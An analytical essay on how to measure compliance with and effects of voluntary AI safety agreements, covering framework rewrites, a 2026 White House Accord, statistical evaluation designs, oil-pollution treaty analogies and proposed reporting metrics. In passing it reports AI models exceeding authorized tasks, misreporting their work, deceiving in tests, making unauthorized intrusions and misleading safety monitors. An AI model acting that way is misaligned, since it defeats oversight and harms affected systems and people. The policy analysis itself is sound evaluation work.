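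In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI still requires safeguards before release but may relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Relaxing safeguards in this way is like returning fire after the other side breaks a truce, except that most of the harm would fall on the public. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users.

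Anthropic has changed its framework several times. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next tier of models to exclude threats from the most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. It made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its original commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if it stopped alone while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. It now commits to delay only in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it is ahead of its rivals and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, including the ones that METR reviewed.

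Whether this kind of rewriting is a violation depends first on which text we judge it by. A company that amends its framework and then follows the amended version hasn't violated the framework, because the old term is no longer in force. It hasn't necessarily violated the Seoul commitments either, because they allow companies' approaches to evolve if the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their new versions with explanations.

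In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds. This promise is in the agreement itself, so no company can remove it by editing its own policy. If Anthropic kept training a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds because a competitor was doing the same, it would violate the Seoul commitments whatever its 2026 policy allows. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a signatory could avoid the strictest promise in the series, without breaking it, by raising the relevant threshold before continuing.

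When the parties to a ceasefire replace it with a new one, they agree on the new terms together. A company that amends its framework is more like an army that moves the demarcation line by itself and then announces the new position. Announcing the change is much better than keeping it secret, but outsiders would still want to know whether it made the company's commitments weaker or stronger.

Rewriting a promise usually doesn't violate the agreement, but it can be evidence that the agreement constrains very little. An evaluator should judge each company against both the framework in force now and the one in force when it signed. A company that meets the current framework but would have failed the earlier one complies only because its promise got easier. Rewriting a rule years before it first applies may reflect better knowledge of the risks, but a change made a week before deserves more suspicion,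 even if the company had good reasons for it.

### The Accord's first deadlines

When Trump signed the Accord, he said he would appoint someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would also monitor it, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. The administration has since set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By mid-October the task force had formally adopted its charter (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates.

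| Deadline | What the companies agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much authority the team has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process and timetable for internal controls | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
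| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | When the controls themselves must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

The wording comes from the White House statement, as The Jerusalem Post and Stan reported it. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. That should be convenient, but it makes an industry body the channel between the companies and the officials who are supposed to watch them.

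None of these dates had arrived by early December, so the main progress was a charter and a timetable. Anthropic may be ahead of the others, because METR's staff have had wide access to its internal tools since October. It isn't clear whether that arrangement counts as hiring an external auditor under the Accord.

The deadlines are in an odd order. Companies must hire auditors a month before the audit standards are due. Board committees must review compliance by 31 January, the same day the standards are due and quite possibly before any auditor has reported. A committee that met that day might have little to review except a contract and a new policy.

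Past behavior suggests that most of the companies will meet the December dates. Five of the six signatories (all but xAI, which did not sign in 2023) were in the study of the 2023 commitments, and their scores average 71%, well above the overall average. Hiring an auditor is also a more definite task than most of the 2023 promises. The record gives less reason for confidence about promises that are hard to check from outside, such as good internal controls.

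Much will depend on whom the companies hire. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could accept a narrow scope, or review controls it had helped to design, and the company would still have met its commitment. Desai proposes remedies that include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain from such rules. Her description of the gap is still right, as anyone can check in the one-page Accord.

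### Self-policing or unenforceable?

Trump described what he saw at the signing as "tremendous self-policing". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, argued that companies that neglect safety would be punished under existing laws, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

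Critics were harsh from the first day, when Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) collected some of their reactions. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Safety advocates replied to Sacks that the laws he had in mind apply only after the damage is done.

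Sacks has a point that voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include companies that knowingly break a public promise. A promise of "robust internal controls" is so vague that it would be difficult to prove false, whereas a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is much easier to check. The new dates may therefore have made the Accord slightly more enforceable, even though they carry no penalties of their own.

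Both camps could be right, since companies can police themselves well for a time under an agreement that nobody can enforce. The agreement is weakest when an auditor finds a serious problem in a model that the company wants to release. Under the Accord, the finding goes to a committee of the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International. The agency would then know about the problem before the release and could ask why it went ahead, though the change would not force the company to fix anything.

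## How can an effect be estimated when only a handful of companies sign?

Evaluators can only roughly estimate what an agreement with six signatories changed. They can compare companies that joined at different times, for example, or record forecasts of what each company would have done without the agreement. For a single decision, such as a cancelled release, they have to weigh the agreement against the company's other reasons for it.

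Estimating an effect from a few companies is harder because AI capability is rising at all of them, and at an increasing rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. The 2025 trend in incidents would therefore be a poor basis for predicting 2027.

New laws are taking effect at the same time as the agreements. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a law that changes signatories and non-signatories equally. But SB 53 puts its strictest duties on the largest developers, which are also the most likely to sign agreements, so part of the law's effect could be mistaken for the agreement's.

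Companies also copy each other, so comparing signatories with non-signatories can understate an agreement's effect. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei encourages such copying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If every signatory hires an auditor because of an agreement and half of the non-signatories copy them, the comparison will show only half of the effect on the signatories and none of the effect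 on the others.

### How little a small group can prove

A permutation test shows how much a comparison between a few companies can prove. The evaluator calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if the label "signatory" were assigned at random. This frequency is the p-value, and researchers usually want it to be below 5%.

Suppose eight companies build similar models and one of them signs an agreement. Over the next year, its serious incidents fall by 50%, while those of the other seven fall by between 5% and 40%. If signing did nothing, each of the eight was equally likely to have the largest fall, so the chance that the signatory did is 1/8, or 12.5%. This is the p-value, and with only eight companies it can't be lower, even if the signatory's incidents fall by 99%.

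When six of twelve companies sign, there are 924 possible sets of signatories. If the actual signatories have the six largest falls, only one of those sets produces a gap that large, so the p-value is 1/924, or about 0.1%. The table applies the same calculation to some real and possible comparisons.

| Comparison | Ways to hand out the labels | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One signatory among eight companies | 8 | 12.5% |
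| Apple against the other fifteen White House signatories, before Apple joined | 16 | 6.3% |
| Three of the Accord's six signatories, inspected before the other three | 20 | 5% |
| The Accord's six signatories against Amazon and Microsoft | 28 | 3.6% |
| Six signatories among twelve companies | 924 | 0.1% |
| The seven companies that signed in July 2023 against the nine that had not yet signed | 11,440 | Below 0.01% |

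The Accord could only just pass the 5% test, and only if Amazon and Microsoft both did worse than all six signatories. If even one signatory did worse than either of them, the p-value would be at least 7%.

A permutation test can only rule out luck. It treats signing as random, but companies choose whether to sign. Even with a p-value of 0.1%, the six signers could be companies that were already careful and did nothing new after signing. The five designs below deal with this problem in different ways.

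### Companies that joined at different times

The sixteen White House signatories joined in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024, so those that had not yet signed can serve as a comparison for those that had. An evaluator would need to know roughly which month each company adopted each practice. The compliance study of the sixteen gives each company only one score, for the end of 2024, so someone would have to date the evidence for each practice.

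Even with dates, the comparison is good for only about two months. Between July and September 2023, an evaluator can compare seven signatories with nine other companies, which is enough for a permutation test. But few companies could build a program to detect insider threats in two months. From September 2023 to July 2024, the only company left for comparison was Apple, which makes most of its money from devices and is a poor comparison for OpenAI.

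Using the July group as the comparison for the September group gives a wrong estimate if the effect grows over time. Suppose the commitments raise every signatory's score by 2 points a month from the day it signs. Between September 2023 and July 2024 both groups gain 20 points, so the estimated effect is zero.

### What a company promised and what it didn't

An evaluator can also study one company at a time, comparing its behavior on matters covered by its promises with its behavior on similar matters it left out. Lupu made a similar comparison between human rights whose violations are easy to prove in court and those whose violations are hard to prove. Under the Accord, for example, a company promises to hire an external auditor, but the published accounts of the terms include no promise to publish the auditor's findings. Rising capability and public anger should affect both practices, so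 their effects should largely cancel out in the comparison.

The evaluator needs a list of promised practices and comparable unpromised ones, preferably drawn up on the day of signing, and scores for both from before and after that day. If a company's score rises from 40 to 70 on the promised practices and from 40 to 50 on the others, the agreement may explain 20 points of the 30-point rise.

The agreement may also explain none of these points. Suppose both scores would have risen by 20 points without it, and the company moved staff from unpromised work to promised work. The scores would still be 70 and 50, though the company did no more for safety overall. The design can also underestimate the effect, because an auditor hired to keep a promise may improve practices that nobody promised, and that benefit would be subtracted from the estimate.

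Companies also tend to promise what they already planned to do. An evaluator can reduce this problem by excluding practices a company announced before signing, but cannot exclude plans the company kept private.

### A synthetic control

Isaksen uses a method called synthetic control, which compares each member of a pollution treaty with a weighted mix of non-members. The mix's record after the agreement is an estimate of what the member would have done without it.

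Suppose a signatory had 12, 10 and 9 incidents per million agent runs in the three half-years before it signed. Over the same period, two companies that did not sign had 16, 14 and 13 (company A) and 8, 6 and 5 (company B). An equal mix of A and B matches the signatory's record exactly. In the half-year after the agreement, A had 11 and B had 5, so the signatory would be expected to have 8 without the agreement. If it had 6, the estimated effect is 2 fewer incidents per million runs.

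Estimating the effect requires years of incident rates measured in the same way by the signatory and several non-signatories, and no such record exists. Even if their rates matched over three half-years, that could be a coincidence. Agents capable of breaking into other companies' systems are too new to have a longer record.

A synthetic control is a weighted average of non-signatories, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the signatory builds the most capable models and has more incidents than any company outside the agreement, no set of weights will match its past. Evaluators usually test a synthetic control by pretending that each non-signatory signed and checking whether the method finds an equally large "effect" there. With only Amazon and Microsoft available for this test, the p-value can't go below one in three.

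### Inspections in random order

Inspectors could use a lottery to choose what to check. They would need a complete list of what there is to inspect, such as every frontier model a signatory has trained, including those it uses only internally. They would also need the right to examine whatever is drawn.

Suppose they make three random checks at each of the Accord's six signatories, and all 18 come back clean. If a share p of all cases were violations, the chance of missing them every time would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself 18 times. The evaluator looks for the largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

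(1 − p)^18 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15

After 18 clean checks, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 15%. For any single company, three clean checks are compatible with a rate as high as 63%. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 clean checks in a row. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the limit after 18 clean checks doubles to about 31%.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of inspections by drawing lots to decide which companies are inspected first. If three of the six companies are inspected in spring and the other three in autumn, the evaluator can compare the two groups over the summer. Because the companies didn't choose their own dates, selection can't explain a difference between the groups, but chance still can. There are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 5%. Drawing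 lots among individual models or product teams would give many more combinations.

The Accord gives all six companies the same deadline for hiring an auditor, so that deadline doesn't create early and late groups to compare. But the Accord hasn't yet set deadlines for finishing the first audits, so the companies and the White House task force could still easily draw lots for those dates.

The design has weaknesses even when the lottery is fair. Companies waiting their turn may fix problems early, which makes the inspections look less useful than they are. A company can also leave a model off the list. And because every company in the comparison has signed, it measures only the effect of inspections, which is part of the agreement's full effect.

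### Forecasts recorded before a deadline

Before a deadline, an evaluator can ask forecasters how likely each company would be to take the required step if there were no agreement. Suppose six companies agree to have an external auditor by 31 December, and the forecasts are 90%, 80%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 20%. These add up to 3.5, the number of companies expected to have auditors without the agreement. If all six have them, the estimated effect is 2.5 companies. Forecasters will disagree, but if their totals range from 2 to 5, the estimated effect is between 1 and 4.

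The method works with any number of companies, even one. It needs questions with clear answers, forecasters with a good track record, and a public, dated copy of the forecasts.

The main weakness of forecasting is that nobody can check a forecast about a world without the agreement. An evaluator can test the forecasters on related questions that will get an answer, such as whether Amazon and Microsoft will hire auditors by the same date. In early December 2026, an evaluator could still have recorded forecasts before the Accord's first deadlines, but the companies had signed more than two months earlier. Forecasters would have had to ignore everything the companies had already done because they signed. Forecasts from August 2026, before the Accord, would have been much better.

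### OpenAI shelves a model

None of the five designs can show why a company made a particular decision. To find that out, an evaluator has to establish when the company made it and what it knew at the time, and then check which explanations fit those facts.

On 28 September 2026, the day before the Accord was signed, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorized task and on telling users what work it had done. Internal tests also found more deception than in the previous model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

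The Accord could have caused this only if OpenAI acted in anticipation, wanting to look responsible when it arrived at the White House. That is possible, but OpenAI was already holding models back. It had delayed parts of the development of GPT-6 Astra to test more safeguards before releasing it in September, and it had separately paused work on highly capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

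The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with unmanageable risks appears to fit the decision better, but Jain didn't describe the risks as unmanageable. She said the company's own bar for releasing a model to users was extremely high.

Several other explanations fit at least as well. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, whether or not its maker has signed an agreement. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had accessed Australian government medical data and the company had apparently taken weeks to tell officials. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so a more deceptive successor would have been hard to defend.

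Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt aimed at investors. He doubted this because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Some users were also promising to switch to Anthropic, and the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference.

The test results and the recent incidents are enough to explain the decision, so the Accord probably had almost no effect on it. The decision also had limited practical consequences, because OpenAI planned to keep building on the same base model, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

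### Anthropic's delay as a unilateral ceasefire

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

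Amodei said the six-week pause in pretraining was to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

No agreement required this. The Accord says nothing about delaying a model, and Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause nine months earlier.

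The closest parallel to Anthropic's delay in the ceasefire research is a unilateral truce, like those the FARC declared during the Havana talks, in which one side stops, hopes for a response, and stays free to start again. The delay looks more like the FARC's short early truces than its later open-ended one. It has an approximate end date and covers only one activity, and the company's other research has continued.

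Like the FARC, Anthropic chose its own timing, and a company may announce a delay when its training run wasn't ready anyway. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but only an internal schedule from before the decision could show that the run would otherwise have begun in November.

Pressure from staff is a plausible cause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies (later 1,386 signatories), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. After that, starting a larger training run on schedule would have been awkward.

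The delay may also have had a commercial benefit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, a week after dipping below their IPO price. This weakens the idea that the delay was purely a sacrifice, but it is poor evidence of motive, because a company can't count on investors to welcome a late product and the essay announcing the delay also contained other news.

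The passage explaining the delay does not mention the Accord, and staff pressure and Amodei's own public position explain the decision better. The Accord may still have been a background factor, since its deadlines for control standards and board reviews also fall in January.

The delay could still influence other companies. Researchers could check whether any rival postpones a training run in the following months. Altman promised to copy Anthropic's embedded evaluators within days, but hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying its next model.

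### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of difference

The day after Amodei's announcement, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It estimates that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

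The Project uses a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. With it, the Project estimates when AI will reach certain levels of ability, with and without a given restraint, and compares the dates. The results vary widely with the assumptions, so the Project reports the median.

Lifland's estimate is low largely because he assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models, and the delayed run can use what they learn. By this estimate, only about one day in 17 of the 42-day delay carries through to the outcome.

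The same model gives much larger figures for a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the Project's model to estimate when AI would reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of any human.

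| Restraint | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
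| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

A 14-day wait does more than a single 42-day delay because it applies to every new model, and so slows each cycle of AI improving AI. Gould and Bostock still consider the gains small, because during each wait researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

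These numbers depend heavily on the model. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) used a variant in which AI gets better more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value. That change alone moved the forecast date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. Estimates of a delay are probably steadier than the dates, because a wrong assumption affects the forecasts both with and without the restraint. The Project also favors a pause in AI research and thinks Anthropic's steps don't go far enough, so a low estimate suits its argument. But the reasoning is sound, since a company that postpones one stage of its work and carries on with the rest will lose much less time than the length of the delay.

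Competition could reduce the effect further. If a rival is two weeks behind Anthropic and doesn't slow down, Anthropic can delay dangerous capabilities by at most two weeks, however long it waits.

An agreement could also change conduct without changing the outcome much. Suppose all six signatories of the Accord promised to delay their next pretraining run by six weeks, and all six did. Every company would have changed its conduct, so compliance and the effect on the immediate objective would both be complete. But if their other research continued, dangerous capabilities might arrive only a few days later than they would have without the agreement.

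However, Amodei gave better security and alignment as the main reasons for the delay, and the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure either. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing the weights of its next model, the delay will have been worth far more than a few days. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how well Anthropic protected its weights in November and how well it protects them when the run begins. METR's staff inside the company may be the only ones able to find out.

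## What should an AI safety agreement report?

Tanker crews widely ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, while tanker owners mostly obeyed rules about what equipment to install. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared the two kinds of rule in *Regime design matters* (1994). His result is a good guide to which promises an AI safety agreement should contain, but it is less helpful for deciding what signatories should report.

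Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo would fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. About 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, clung to the tank walls, and captains pumped it into the sea with the water. Tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, according to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995).

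MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limited how much oil captains could discharge. Within 50 miles of the coast, a tanker could leave no visible oil on the water. Farther out, it could discharge at most 60 litres a mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on the whole voyage. MARPOL also required large tankers to have separate ballast tanks, a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both, depending on when they were built.

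Oil companies helped propose the discharge limits, which they thought were the cheaper solution. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules. The separate ballast tanks they required added $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and earned the owner nothing. Compliance was still far higher with the equipment rules. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same years, so the difference can't be due to some countries being more willing than others.

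Mitchell gives several reasons. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had the required tanks, while proving an illegal discharge usually meant catching the ship in the act. A port could detain a ship without them, which cost the owner money immediately. Governments could use inspectors they already had. And a captain whose ballast never touched the oil had much less oily water to dump, so the rule prevented violations instead of relying on fear of punishment.

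This suggests that AI agreements should favor promises whose results an outsider can inspect. "We will run hacking tests only on machines with no connection to the internet" is better than "we will monitor our hacking tests", because an auditor can examine the machines, and a model on such a machine can't attack a stranger's database even if nobody is watching. But tankers could also be detained, and no one can detain a model under the 2026 Accord, so its visible obligations, such as hiring an auditor, may not work as well as ballast tanks did.

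### When the equipment is there and the harm continues

A visible obligation is useful only if meeting it reduces the harm. In *Oil in the Sea III* (2003), the US National Research Council estimated that tankers would discharge about 7,400 tonnes of cargo oil a year if all of them followed MARPOL. The estimate rose to about 36,400 tonnes when it assumed that between 90% and 99% complied, depending on tanker size. In this calculation, the tankers that break the rules have broken discharge monitors or deliberately bypass them. They make up about 8% of tankers and release 81% of the oil. Although the compliance rates are assumptions, a high real rate could also leave much of the harm in place, since 92% compliance here results in about five times as much pollution as full compliance.

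Even the higher figure is a tiny fraction of the million tons of earlier decades. The equipment probably caused much of the drop, though the two estimates used different methods and the oil price rises of the 1970s gave owners another reason to waste less.

Equipment has done less to stop ships from discharging oily water from their engine rooms. Large ships carry a separator to clean this water before discharge, but using it takes time, and some crews bypass it. The US Coast Guard's 2020 inspection report describes piping that a crew had altered for this purpose, according to Riviera's *A pattern of oily water separator tampering across USCG reports*. Scientists using satellite images counted 90,411 oil slicks from ships between 2014 and 2019, but authorities received reports of only 474 pollution incidents, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Only 0.5% of 90,000 Oil Slicks Reported* (2025).

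Unlike separate ballast tanks, a separator works only if the crew turns it on. An external auditor is more like the separator, because it helps only if the company shows it the important systems and acts on its findings. An agreement that relies on auditors should therefore report figures on what happens after the company hires them.

### Nine figures

The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *MRV* (2010) surveyed how treaty bodies review their members. Every system it covered combined the members' own reports with other information, such as input from experts or the treaty's staff. The table likewise gives each figure a source other than the signatory's word wherever practical. The last column gives the easiest way to make the figure look better than it should.

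| Figure | Formula | Source | How a signatory could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations met on time | Obligations met by their due date ÷ obligations due | The agreement's text, checked by the auditor | Split an easy obligation into several, or write vague ones |
| Violations | A count for each level of severity and each kind of finder (company, auditor, outsider) | Company logs, the auditor's separate list, reports from victims | Grade violations as minor, or merge several into one |
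| Activity | Hours of agent use, and training runs above a set size | Billing and computing records | Add many hours of harmless use |
| Monitoring | Share of activity monitored, and staged violations caught ÷ staged violations planted | The auditor, who plants them without warning | Learn what staged violations look like |
| Delays | Days from violation to detection, detection to disclosure, and detection to repair | Dated logs | Leave out unfinished cases |
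| Forecast | Violations expected without the agreement − violations that occurred | Independent forecasters, who publish before the agreement starts | Choose pessimistic forecasters |
| Activity out of scope | Activity the agreement doesn't cover ÷ all activity, with the violations there | Company and contractor records | Use a contractor that nobody lists |
| Changes to terms | A dated list, marking each change as stricter or looser | Saved copies of every version | Call a looser rule a clarification |
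| Items withheld | A count for each reason | The auditor, who sees the items | Combine many items into one |

An AI safety agreement should define at the start what counts as one violation, and anyone who later changes the definition should recalculate the old figures. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by two models, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the institute explained that these came from a few connected behaviors and were not 19 separate incidents. Either way of counting is defensible, but switching from counting actions to counting behaviors would cut most of the total without any change in the models.

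Auditors can measure the detection rate directly by staging violations, whereas comparing two separate lists only gives an estimate. If an auditor plants 40 fake break-ins in a company's test records and the company's monitors flag 30, the detection rate is about 75%. That figure will be too high if real break-ins are harder to spot than fake ones. The Mythos 5 case suggests they can be, because that model's own reasoning misled the monitors.

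Unfinished cases distort reported delays just as unfinished ceasefires distort average length. If a company repairs nine flaws in 10 days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, the average for completed repairs is 10 days. The report should therefore give the number of open cases and the age of the oldest one beside the median delay.

The forecast estimates what would have happened without the agreement, which the Oslo-Potsdam score also needs. It has to cover the same activity and use the same definition of a violation as the later count. A change to the agreement's terms between the forecast and the count can easily mean they can't be compared.

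Someone also has to make the final decision about whether the terms have been met. The policy writer Dean Ball has asked advocates of a pause agreement between the United States and China which metric the two countries would have to satisfy before resuming, who would decide that they had, and what would happen if one side disagreed (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*). These questions apply to smaller agreements too. If a company and its auditor grade the same violation differently, the report should give both grades.

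### Why totals and rates are both needed

Suppose the companies in an agreement had 40 incidents during 2 million hours of agent use in one quarter, and 60 during 6 million hours in the same quarter a year later. The total rose by half, while the rate fell by half:

40 ÷ 2 = 20 incidents per million hours

60 ÷ 6 = 10 incidents per million hours

The rate is the better guide to how carefully the companies behave, but the total better reflects harm, because the people whose systems the agents broke into suffered 60 incidents no matter how many hours passed without one. If the incidents were about equally bad in both years, total harm grew by 50%.

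At the old rate, 6 million hours of use would have produced 120 incidents instead of 60, but the agreement prevented 60 incidents only if it had no influence on the hours. Part of the Accord's stated purpose is to build trust with customers, and customers who trust agents will use them more. If use would have reached only 2.5 million hours without the agreement, there would have been 50 incidents at the old rate. The agreement would then have made agents safer per hour and still caused 10 more incidents.

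A rate can also fall because the mix of work changes. Here is one way to get the same totals:

| | Risky work, first year | Risky work, second year | Routine work, first year | Routine work, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 million | 1.2 million | 1 million | 4.8 million |
| Incidents | 38 | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Incidents per million hours | 38 | 42 | 2 | 2.1 |

The agents became slightly worse at both kinds of work. The overall rate halved only because most of the new hours were routine. A company could lower its overall rate by adding many hours of answering customer emails. Splitting activity into a few types by risk removes most of this problem, provided companies can't quietly move work from one type to another.

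### A quarterly report, and how to read it

Imagine six companies, A to F, whose agreement took effect on 1 January 2028. It bars their AI agents from entering any system without permission, and each unauthorized entry is one violation. Their report for the last quarter of 2028 could fit on a page.

| Item | October–December 2028 | October–December 2027, before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations met on time | 10 of 12 | (none due) |
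| Violations recorded | 60 | 40 |
| Minor / serious / severe | 45 / 12 / 3 | 27 / 11 / 2 |
| Found by company / auditor / outsiders | 36 / 18 / 6 | 30 / 0 / 10 |
| Violations at A, B, C, D, E, F | 14, 11, 3, 12, 15, 5 | 8, 7, 6, 7, 8, 4 |
| Found by the company itself, A to F | 9, 7, 2, 5, 13, 0 | 7, 5, 5, 5, 6, 2 |
| Agent use | 6 million hours | 2 million hours |
| Large training runs | 9 | 5 |
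| Share of agent use monitored | 80% | 60% |
| Staged violations caught | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Median days to detect / disclose / repair | 9 / 20 / 12 | 31 / 45 / 30 |
| Violations not yet repaired | 7 | 2 |
| Forecast without the agreement, published December 2027 | 130 violations, including undetected ones (range 90 to 200) | |
| Agent use outside the agreement | 2 million hours, 24 violations recorded | 0.2 million hours, 2 violations recorded |
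| Changes to terms | 1 November: contractors' work no longer covered (looser). 1 December: disclosure due in 15 days, not 30 (stricter) | |
| Items withheld | 14 (9 unrepaired flaws, 3 at a victim's request, 2 trade secrets) | |

An evaluator would start with detection and return to the first line later. The auditor tested the 2027 monitoring software on the same 40 staged violations, so the detection rates of 50% for 2027 and 75% for 2028 are comparable. If the staged cases are a fair guide to real ones, the companies had about 80 violations in each year (40 ÷ 0.5 in 2027 and 60 ÷ 0.75 in 2028). Better searching would then explain the entire increase from 40 to 60 detected violations. The larger share of minor violations fits this, because an auditor who searches harder will mostly find small violations that had been missed before.

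Forty staged cases give only a rough estimate of the rates. Allowing for chance, the true number of violations could be from about 70 to 100 in 2028 and from 60 to 120 in 2027, so the report can't show whether the number rose or fell. But violations per hour almost certainly fell. Even 100 violations in 6 million hours in 2028 would be only 17 per million hours, while 60 in 2 million hours in 2027 would be 30.

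An estimate of 80 violations, compared with a forecast of 130, suggests that the agreement prevented about 50. Given the forecast's range, it could have prevented anywhere from 10 to 120.

The change of 1 November would then worry the evaluator, because the forecast covered contractors' work and the count no longer does. Use outside the agreement rose tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 million hours. If it had only tripled, like the rest, we would expect about 6 recorded violations there instead of 24, so the other 18 probably belong in the comparison. The contractors' detection rate is unknown because nobody planted staged violations there. If it is 50%, the 18 recorded violations imply 36 real ones, which brings the total to 116. The agreement's apparent effect then shrinks from 50 violations to 14, well inside the forecast's margin of error.

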